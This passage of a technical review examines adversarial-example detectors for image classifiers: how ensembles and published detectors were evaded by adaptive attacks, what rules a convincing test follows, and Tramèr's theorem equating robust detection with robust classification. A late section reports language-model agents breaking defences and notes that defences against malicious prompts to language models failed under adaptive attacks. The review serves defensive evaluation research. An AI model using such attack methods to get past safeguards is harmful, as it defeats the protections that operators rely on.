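In the side-by-side tests, different detectors missed different attacks. In the 2021 review, for example, feature squeezing missed strong PGD attacks that the density detector and NIC caught. An obvious response is to run several detectors and reject any input that at least one flags.

If three detectors each catch 70% of adversarial examples and their misses are independent, 0.3³, or 2.7%, get past all three. That calculation doesn't apply to an informed attacker, who searches for an input that all three miss.

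False positives also add up, whatever the attacker knows. Three detectors with independent false positive rates of 5% wrongly flag about 14% of ordinary inputs between them. To bring the total back to 5%, each would have to run at about 1.7%, where it would catch fewer adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found an extreme case in 2017 when they tested a detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, which chained linear classifiers, one per convolutional layer, and accepted an image only if all of them did. Li and Li had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of the adversarial examples an early attack produced on ImageNet, with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, that classifier caught 62% and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary images. The whole chain wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

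### Three detectors at once

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, the 2017 study in which He and colleagues evaded feature squeezing, examined whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. The attacker had perfect knowledge in every test. Feature squeezing is itself a combination of squeezers, and on MNIST the combination was only slightly harder to evade than the best single squeezer.

He and colleagues also attacked an ensemble by Abbasi and Gagné that uses 21 networks for ten classes. One network is trained on all the classes, and each of the others is trained on a subset chosen from the mistakes that FGSM most often causes. When the networks disagree, the system has low confidence and can reject the input. He and colleagues looked for MNIST images that every relevant network put in the same wrong class, and they found one for every original image. The mean distortion was 2.50, which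 is 81% more than an attacker needed to fool a single network. It was only 1.86 for the wrong classes that FGSM often produces, which the design was meant to guard against.

Their last test is closest to what a defender might try, because it combines three detectors that nobody had designed to work together:

- Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell original images from adversarial ones.
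- Metzen and colleagues did the same with the activations of the classifier's inner layers. This is the inner-layer detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked.
- Feinman and colleagues contributed kernel density estimation.

The combined detector rejects an image if any of the three does. To attack it on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used the eleventh-class method that Carlini and Wagner had used on the inner-layer detector. The mean distortion rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly over the image, 0.18 is a change of about 0.003 per pixel value, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

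With fixed thresholds, a detector that rejects whatever any of its members rejects can't be easier to evade than its strongest member. He and colleagues concluded that it was barely harder. Combining detectors may have helped slightly more than that, since the three together raised distortion by about 60% in their test, while the inner-layer detector alone had raised it by 34% on Carlini and Wagner's network. The comparison is loose because the networks differ. Either way, the attacker's images still look unchanged.

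He and colleagues made adversarial examples against each detector and tested them on the other two to find out why combining the detectors helped so little.

| Examples made to evade | Pass Gong's detector | Pass Metzen's detector | Pass Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

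An attacker who knows only about Metzen's detector gets past Gong's 51% of the time and Feinman's 92% of the time. Since Gong's catches 49% of the attacker's examples and Feinman's catches 8%, at least 43% must pass all three. If Gong's and Feinman's detectors were independent and each caught 70%, 9% would pass all three.

He and colleagues attributed this to transfer between detectors, but the table only partly supports that explanation. Examples made against the density detector rarely pass the other two. Nearly everything passes the density detector, probably because density estimation hardly works on CIFAR-10, as Carlini and Wagner had found, so it adds little to any combination. Transfer does occur about half the time between Gong's and Metzen's detectors, which are both networks trained on adversarial examples.

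The experiment therefore covers two similar detectors and one that was weak on this dataset. It doesn't rule out a better-chosen combination, but it shows that a defender can't multiply the detectors' miss rates to get the combined rate. From their work on dropout, Carlini and Wagner thought randomised defences were the most promising research direction, provided that someone could find a way to eliminate transfer.

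### Rules for a convincing test

He et al. found the combination's weakness only by attacking the combination as a whole. Carlini and Wagner had ended their 2017 study with five recommendations for testing a detector, and remarked that most of the papers they examined followed none of them.

1. Use a strong attack. FGSM and JSMA are reasonable first tests, but most detectors that catch them fail against stronger attacks. Li and Li's detector is one example.
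2. Show that an attacker who knows the defence fails. This means running a strong iterative attack on an objective that includes the detector.
3. Report the detection rate and the false positive rate, including at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags ordinary images, and useless if it flags most of them.
4. Test on more than MNIST.
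5. Release the code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done so, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them.

The fourth rule comes from cases like a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that looked at an image's principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. The detector worked on MNIST because adversarial examples had much larger values than ordinary digits on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 because MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame. An attack that brightens those pixels slightly stands out. The difference was specific to MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

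The third rule is still the least followed among the detectors compared here. The published detection rates for feature squeezing and NIC all come with false positive rates well above 1%.

### When a failed attack proves little

The second rule is the hardest to follow, because a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial examples are within reach or that the search was poor. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had claimed success against attackers with perfect knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

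They traced the masking to three causes, all of which occur among the detectors and purifiers described earlier.

| Cause | Effect on the search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable slope | The gradient is zero or wrong | Rounding, in feature squeezing and NIC |
| Randomness | The gradient from a single run is a poor guide | Feature squeezing's random cutoff |
| Many network passes in a row | The gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous | Diffusion purifiers |

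In each case the attacker can replace the bad gradient with a usable estimate, for example by averaging over many random runs. A designer may not know that the gradients are masked, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images.
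- Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The results for local intrinsic dimensionality came close to the second sign, because an attack on the classifier alone succeeded where the attack that accounted for the detector had failed.

The sign about unlimited distortion is especially useful for detectors. An attacker who may change the image as much as they like can replace it with an ordinary picture of the wrong class, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate will accept about 95% of such pictures. If a search with no limit succeeds much less often than that, it has missed examples that certainly exist. By this test, the 68% and 24% success rates in Xu and colleagues' reply to He and colleagues reflect weaknesses in the attack and don't show that the other images were safe.

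The preprint of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that an adaptive attack has to come after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender changes the defence in response, the new version has to be attacked afresh, much as a model tuned on its test data needs new test data. The preprint also recommends counting the best attack for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they reduce it to zero.

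Two of the nine defences did not mask their gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031. Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool but does not detect adversarial inputs.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

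Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defences tested against an informed attacker rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and defeated all of them, even though almost all of the thirteen papers had included such a test.

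Defeating these defences took no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical", and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others searched using a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could produce an image that failed as an attack.

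Tramèr and colleagues often defeated detectors by picking an ordinary image from another class and searching for a small change that gave the original image similar features at some inner layer. A detector that reads those features is unlikely to flag the changed image, because they look like the features of an ordinary image. In their adaptive test, NIC's designers instead kept the activations close to those of the original image.

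They also report that many designers claimed their defence worked even better with adversarial training, but in several of these cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had generated the training examples with a weak attack, and a classifier trained on weak examples does not withstand strong ones. An added component can reduce robustness in this way only if it changes the classifier, which a detector that can only reject inputs does not do.

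Tramèr and colleagues aimed to test the defences' evaluations, and said that some versions of these ideas might still improve robustness. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. One team never replied, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Two conditions that pull apart

An informed attack has to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that the usual method, a weighted sum of a classifier term and a detector term, makes many detectors look stronger than they are.

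One reason is that a sum can improve without the attack getting any closer to success. Suppose the attack succeeds only when both terms are below zero. For one image, the classifier term is 1 and the detector term is −5, so the image easily passes the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly. For another, both terms are −0.5, and the attack has succeeded. The sums are −4 and −1, so minimising the sum favours the first image, on which the attack failed. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses its limited change on a condition it has already met. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 penalty avoids part of the problem, since it stops falling once the detector accepts the image.

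The other reason is that the two conditions can pull the search in nearly opposite directions. Suppose two arrows of length 1 start at the current image. The first points east, the direction that best fools the classifier. The second points 0.8 west and 0.6 north, the direction that best evades the detector. A step along either arrow gains 1 unit on its own condition and loses 0.8 on the other, so after one step along each, the attack has gained only 0.2 on each condition.

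Bryniarski and colleagues remove from each arrow the part that works against the other. What remains of the east arrow points 0.36 east and 0.48 north, at right angles to the detector's arrow. A step along it gains 0.36 on the classifier and loses nothing on the detector. What remains of the detector's arrow points 0.6 due north, and a step along it gains 0.36 on the detector and loses nothing on the classifier. Together, these two steps are shorter than the original ones and gain almost twice as much on each condition. In a real network the arrows change direction after every step, so the benefit is less exact, but the steps no longer undo each other's progress. A simpler version of the attack leaves the arrows as they are and, at each step, works only on a condition that the image does not yet meet.

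Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on four recent detectors that nobody had yet broken, none of them among the four compared in this report. The honeypot defence deliberately plants weaknesses in the classifier, so that attacks tend to exploit them and leave a recognisable trace. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a copy that sees a transformed version of the image. The fourth detector uses SPAM features, which are statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, first developed to find hidden messages in images. The attacker had perfect knowledge and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives success rates for the better of the two versions, under limits on how much any pixel value could change.

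| Detector | Dataset | Success in the original tests | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM features | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

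The last column shows that even a defender willing to reject half of all ordinary images would stop few of the attacks on the first three detectors. The result for SPAM features is slightly weaker evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. For the honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis, they sent the adversarial images to the detectors' designers, who confirmed that the images got through.

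Neither version of the attack was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller perturbation limit, the version that removed the conflicting part of each gradient succeeded 37% of the time, while the simpler version succeeded 83% of the time. A designer who had tried only the first would have reported that the detector stopped most attacks. For this kind of reason, Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying their method blindly.

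One response to such attacks is to apply adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this by repeatedly attacking the detector and training it to recognise the resulting inputs. Tramèr and colleagues' finding about adversarial training applies here too, so the detector is likely to be only as good as the attack used in training.

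### Automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own, but automated testing works fairly well for ordinary classifiers. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the ranking when someone finds a better attack. One listed CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A tailored attack lowered this to 73.10%, so a model at 73.71% took first place. Detectors have had no comparable tool, and Bryniarski and colleagues noted that the automated attacks of the time were difficult to apply to them.

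*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the work of researchers who break defences. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and revise its work, receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much each pixel value may change, which is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It must return 1,000 altered images within the limit. The attack succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on the original images. The agent's task is the same as the researcher's, and a program can check the outcome.

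Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 24 are published defences rewritten in clean, simple code for a self-study course, and 51 are research implementations from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of those still would not run after a few hours of work.

The list of papers includes two of the four detectors compared here, feature squeezing and MagNet, but not kernel density estimation or NIC. It also includes local intrinsic dimensionality. The published results for individual defences have no entry under feature squeezing's name, but they include a version of MagNet. Five of the six agent set-ups reduced its accuracy from 71.1% to 0.4% or less, though this version was already much less accurate on ordinary images than the original MagNet. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified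 some defences or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the defence fails in its best form. For MagNet, the attack on copies of the defence had already shown this in 2017.

In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 defences to run as a function from image to prediction and obtained gradients for 22 of these. A single gradient step produced adversarial examples for 13, and an iterative attack did so for 11. The agent never found the right fix for masked gradients, which had also misled the designers in 2018. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

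Scores rose within months. In the July 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. A search found no later scores, and these models are well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what agents can now do.

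*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, where none of twelve defences against malicious prompts held up under strong adaptive attacks, though some had stopped every static attack. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests, compared with at most 50% for the existing ones.

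## Why detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

When no attack on a detector has succeeded, readers still have to decide whether to believe its designers' claims. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge such claims without attacking the detector. Its main theorem shows how to convert any detector that withstands every change within some distance into a classifier that withstands every change within half that distance. The classifier may be far too slow to run, but it needs no new training data. A claim about detection therefore implies a claim about classification, which readers can compare with results for robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than detectors.

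### What counts as success

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. For a chosen distance ε, the system is robust on an ordinary image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. The system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of ordinary images on which it is robust. For a classifier that can't reject, robust accuracy is the share of ordinary images for which it correctly labels every image within ε.

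Under the first condition, every wrongly rejected ordinary image counts as a failure. Without it, a system that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Suppose a system mislabels 5% of ordinary images, wrongly rejects another 5%, and can be fooled by some nearby image in a further 10% of cases. Its robust accuracy with detection is 80%, so the theorem yields a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 80% at ε/2.

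### The proof

Take ε = 8/255 in the L∞ measure, so that no pixel value moves by more than eight brightness steps. Let x be an ordinary image on which the system is robust, and let z be an attacker's version that differs from it by at most four steps per pixel value. The new classifier receives only z and works as follows:

1. Run the system on z. If the system accepts z, return its label. The label is correct because z is within eight steps of x.
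2. If the system rejects z, search all images within four steps of z for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because x is within four steps of z and the system accepts x.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. That image is within four steps of z, and z is within four steps of x, so it is within eight steps of x. The system rejects or correctly labels everything that close to x, and it did not reject this image, so the label is correct.

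The search can succeed without finding x itself. If a pixel value was 100 in x and the attacker raised it to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108, all within eight steps of the original. If the attacker could raise it to 105, the search would cover 101 to 109. The distance halves because that second range leaves out the original value and includes 109, which is nine steps away, where the guarantee no longer holds.

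If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses. When the input differs from x by at most four steps, this happens only if the system rejects x itself, which already counts as a failure.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

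The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to x′ through z is never shorter than going directly. L0, L2 and L∞ all obey it. The system must also be robust to every image within ε, not just the images that certain attacks produce.

### From a robust classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at 4/255 into a detector that is robust at 8/255. For an input z, the detector looks for an image within 4/255 of z that the classifier labels differently. It rejects z if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label for z.

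If this detector accepted a mislabelled z eight steps from x, every image within four steps of z would have the same wrong label, including the image halfway between x and z. But the halfway image is also within four steps of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector can't accept such a z.

Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equivalent, apart from a factor of two in distance and the computation the search requires. A detector built this way rejects every ordinary image too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

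### How much the slow classifier matters

Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values within four steps of its original value, so an exhaustive search would cover up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images. Gradient descent can shorten the search, but it may miss the images that the system accepts. The theorem therefore does not provide a usable classifier or rule out a fast, robust detector.

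Tramèr argued that a strong detection claim should still surprise us. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs extra computation only when it classifies an image. Classifier robustness seems to be limited more by training data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does far worse on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues also proved in 2018 that, on a synthetic task, more robust classifiers need more data however much computation is available.

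Tramèr illustrated the point with two hypothetical CIFAR-10 defences. The first is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, which experts would doubt because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. The second is a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent apart from computing time, although the second sounds more modest.

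### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr then worked out what 14 published detectors implied about classification. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated a lower bound from the rates they did report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of adversarial examples missed + classifier's error rate)

The bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if it fails in two ways. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed at most 19% of adversarial examples, with at most 20% false positives, on a classifier with a 5% error rate. By the bound, this implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distortion of 4. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distortion of 2.

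For 12 of the 14 audited detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any known one. The audit includes Feinman and colleagues' detector, feature squeezing, NIC, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis detector, but not MagNet.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
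| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The 96% for NIC seems too high. NIC wrongly flags 3.8% of ordinary images and a DenseNet mislabels roughly 5%, which would leave about 91%, still above 85%.

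If a detector's reported results imply a classifier better than the best one known, either its designers made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or the detector is weaker than they reported. Tramèr thought the second far more likely, since many of these detectors apply a simple statistical test to a network's features. He also cited a warning sign from Scott Aaronson's list for spotting wrong mathematical breakthroughs: the method seems to prove something much stronger that the authors never discuss.

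Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated the results as if they held for every possible attack. That is a stronger claim than the one made by designers who said only that they could catch attackers unaware of the detector. A high detection rate against such attackers does not imply that a robust classifier exists, because their attacks produce only a few of the images within the allowed distance of the original.

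### The yardstick in 2026

The best classifiers have improved since the audit, so a detector's claimed robustness now has to be higher to look suspicious. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results on RobustBench, whose newest listed model dates from 2024. The last column gives the distance at which a detector with the same robust accuracy would imply an equally good classifier.

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model on ordinary images | Equivalent detector distance |
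|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8/255 |

After the tailored attack described earlier, the best robust classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%. A detector that reached 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 on the same dataset would therefore still imply a large advance in classification.

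The table also shows how much accuracy robust classifiers lose on ordinary images. The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model, and the ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate. A detector with a 5% false positive rate lowers accuracy by at most five points, so if it were equally robust, it would lose less accuracy than either model.

*A Few Large Shifts* reports a result that calls for this check. Under its adaptive attack, adding the detector raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% for one adversarially trained classifier and from 6.84% to 77.44% for another. If the second result held against every attack, and if rejected ordinary images were counted as errors, it would imply a slow classifier with 77% robust accuracy at half the perturbation distance. That would be a remarkable gain from checking a weak network's layers for consistency,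 so the result should be tested with an independent attack before anyone relies on it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The factor of two leaves room for detectors to outperform classifiers at the same perturbation size. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers had about 67% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 2023, whereas Tramèr's 2021 figure for 4/255 was 79%. A system that can reject inputs could therefore do about 12 points better at 8/255 without implying anything new about classification.

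The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, which change one small area of the image as much as the attacker likes, because the usual measure of a patch's size breaks the triangle inequality. For example, if one patch covers the top left corner of an image and a second covers the bottom right, each change is small, but the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole image.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, objected to the way Tramèr and others score rejection. That score does not penalize rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. But if a self-driving car rejects a barely altered speed limit sign, a person may have to step in. Chen and colleagues found that one MNIST defence, CCAT, had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel and rejected only 1.82% of ordinary digits.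 However, for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of at most 0.02 made it reject the image, so an attacker could shut down such a system without causing a misclassification.

They therefore also required the system to label small changes correctly, up to a share α of the full distance ε, and allowed it to reject larger ones. Their theorem, for two classes, starts from any classifier and rejects inputs within δε of its class boundary. The error of the resulting system is at most the classifier's robust error at the distance

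ε′ = max( (α + δ)·ε, (1 − δ)·ε )

With ε = 8/255, the formula gives:

| Changes the system must label correctly | Rejection zone (δε) | Classifier must be robust to |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Up to 2/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
| Up to 4/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 |

The first row is Tramèr's converse. The advantage of rejecting shrinks as the system has to label more of the small changes, and disappears when it has to label all of them.

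Chen and colleagues also built a practical version. It uses ten steps of PGD to look for a differently labelled image within about 1.4/255 of the input, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 57% under a set of adaptive attacks, compared with at most 50% for classifiers that reject low-confidence predictions. However, the best classifiers of the time scored higher without rejecting any inputs.

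Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test images, including any altered ones, before choosing a model. If some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors within 16/255, transduction alone guarantees a low error for attacks of up to 8/255, and adding Tramèr's rejection rule extends this to 24/255. But the method is slow, and it may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical version had 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. The best ordinary classifiers have since reached about the same level without rejecting anything or seeing the test images first.

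### Detectors with a guarantee

Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a given distance can defeat them, so their figures don't depend on how good the attacks were. Tramèr found that their results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% with detection at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

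The general search in Tramèr's converse is too slow for everyday use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, replaced it with a threshold on the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. Suppose that moving an image by a distance d changes its margin by at most K·d. An adversarial example within ε of the original has crossed a class boundary less than ε away, where the margin is zero, so its own margin is at most K·ε. With K = 2 and ε = 0.5, rejecting every input with a margin of 1 or less would catch every adversarial example within ε of its original.

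K is hard to find. Some networks are designed to have a small, known K, but they are less accurate. For ordinary networks, the provable values are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate K near each input. The guarantee then covers only the cases where the estimate is high enough. In CIFAR-10 tests on a standard network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example within range, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them.

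The main drawback is false positives. At an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one version rejected 93.6% of ordinary images. This is expected because the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average distortion of only 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Most ordinary images are therefore within 0.5 of a class boundary, so a detector that rejects every input that close also rejects them.

Adversarial training, which moves the boundaries away from ordinary images, cut the detector's false positive rate to 32.2% while it still caught at least 99% of the adversarial examples. Even so, the detector accepts at most 68% of ordinary images, whereas the best classifier on RobustBench has 87% robust accuracy at the same distance. The method works better at smaller distances, such as 0.1 on ImageNet, where it caught every adversarial example with 3.6% false positives.

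### Attackers and defenders with limited computation

Tramèr's theorem ignores computing time, but real attackers and defenders have limited computing power, which can change what is possible. In 2020, for example, Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to construct a task on which a classifier withstands every attacker with realistic computing power, although no classifier withstands an attacker with unlimited power.

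Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting a malicious input with answering it correctly when the attacker and defender both have limited computation. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task on which a defender can answer malicious inputs correctly but can't detect them.

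*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task allows either a single attack that fools every defender whose computation is below roughly the square root of the attacker's, or a defence that withstands every attacker whose computation is below roughly the square root of the defender's. An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), needed a third possibility, a watermark that proves who owns a model.

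The proof depends on each input having only one correct label. The defender can compare the published model with a private second model and flag inputs on which they disagree, because at least one of them must then be wrong. In a generative task, two different answers can both be right, so a disagreement doesn't show that either model is wrong. The result differs from Tramèr's theorem in more than speed, because it allows arbitrary inputs instead of small changes and measures how often the defender flags whole batches instead of whether the defender catches each input.

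Gluch and colleagues also constructed a generative task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input outperforms any fixed model of limited size. Because the task is generative and specially built, the result doesn't settle whether extra computation at that stage can make image classifiers more robust, which Tramèr had doubted. For image classifiers, the evidence still favours Tramèr's view. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested several defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attacks, none improved on an ordinary robust classifier, and all took longer to run.
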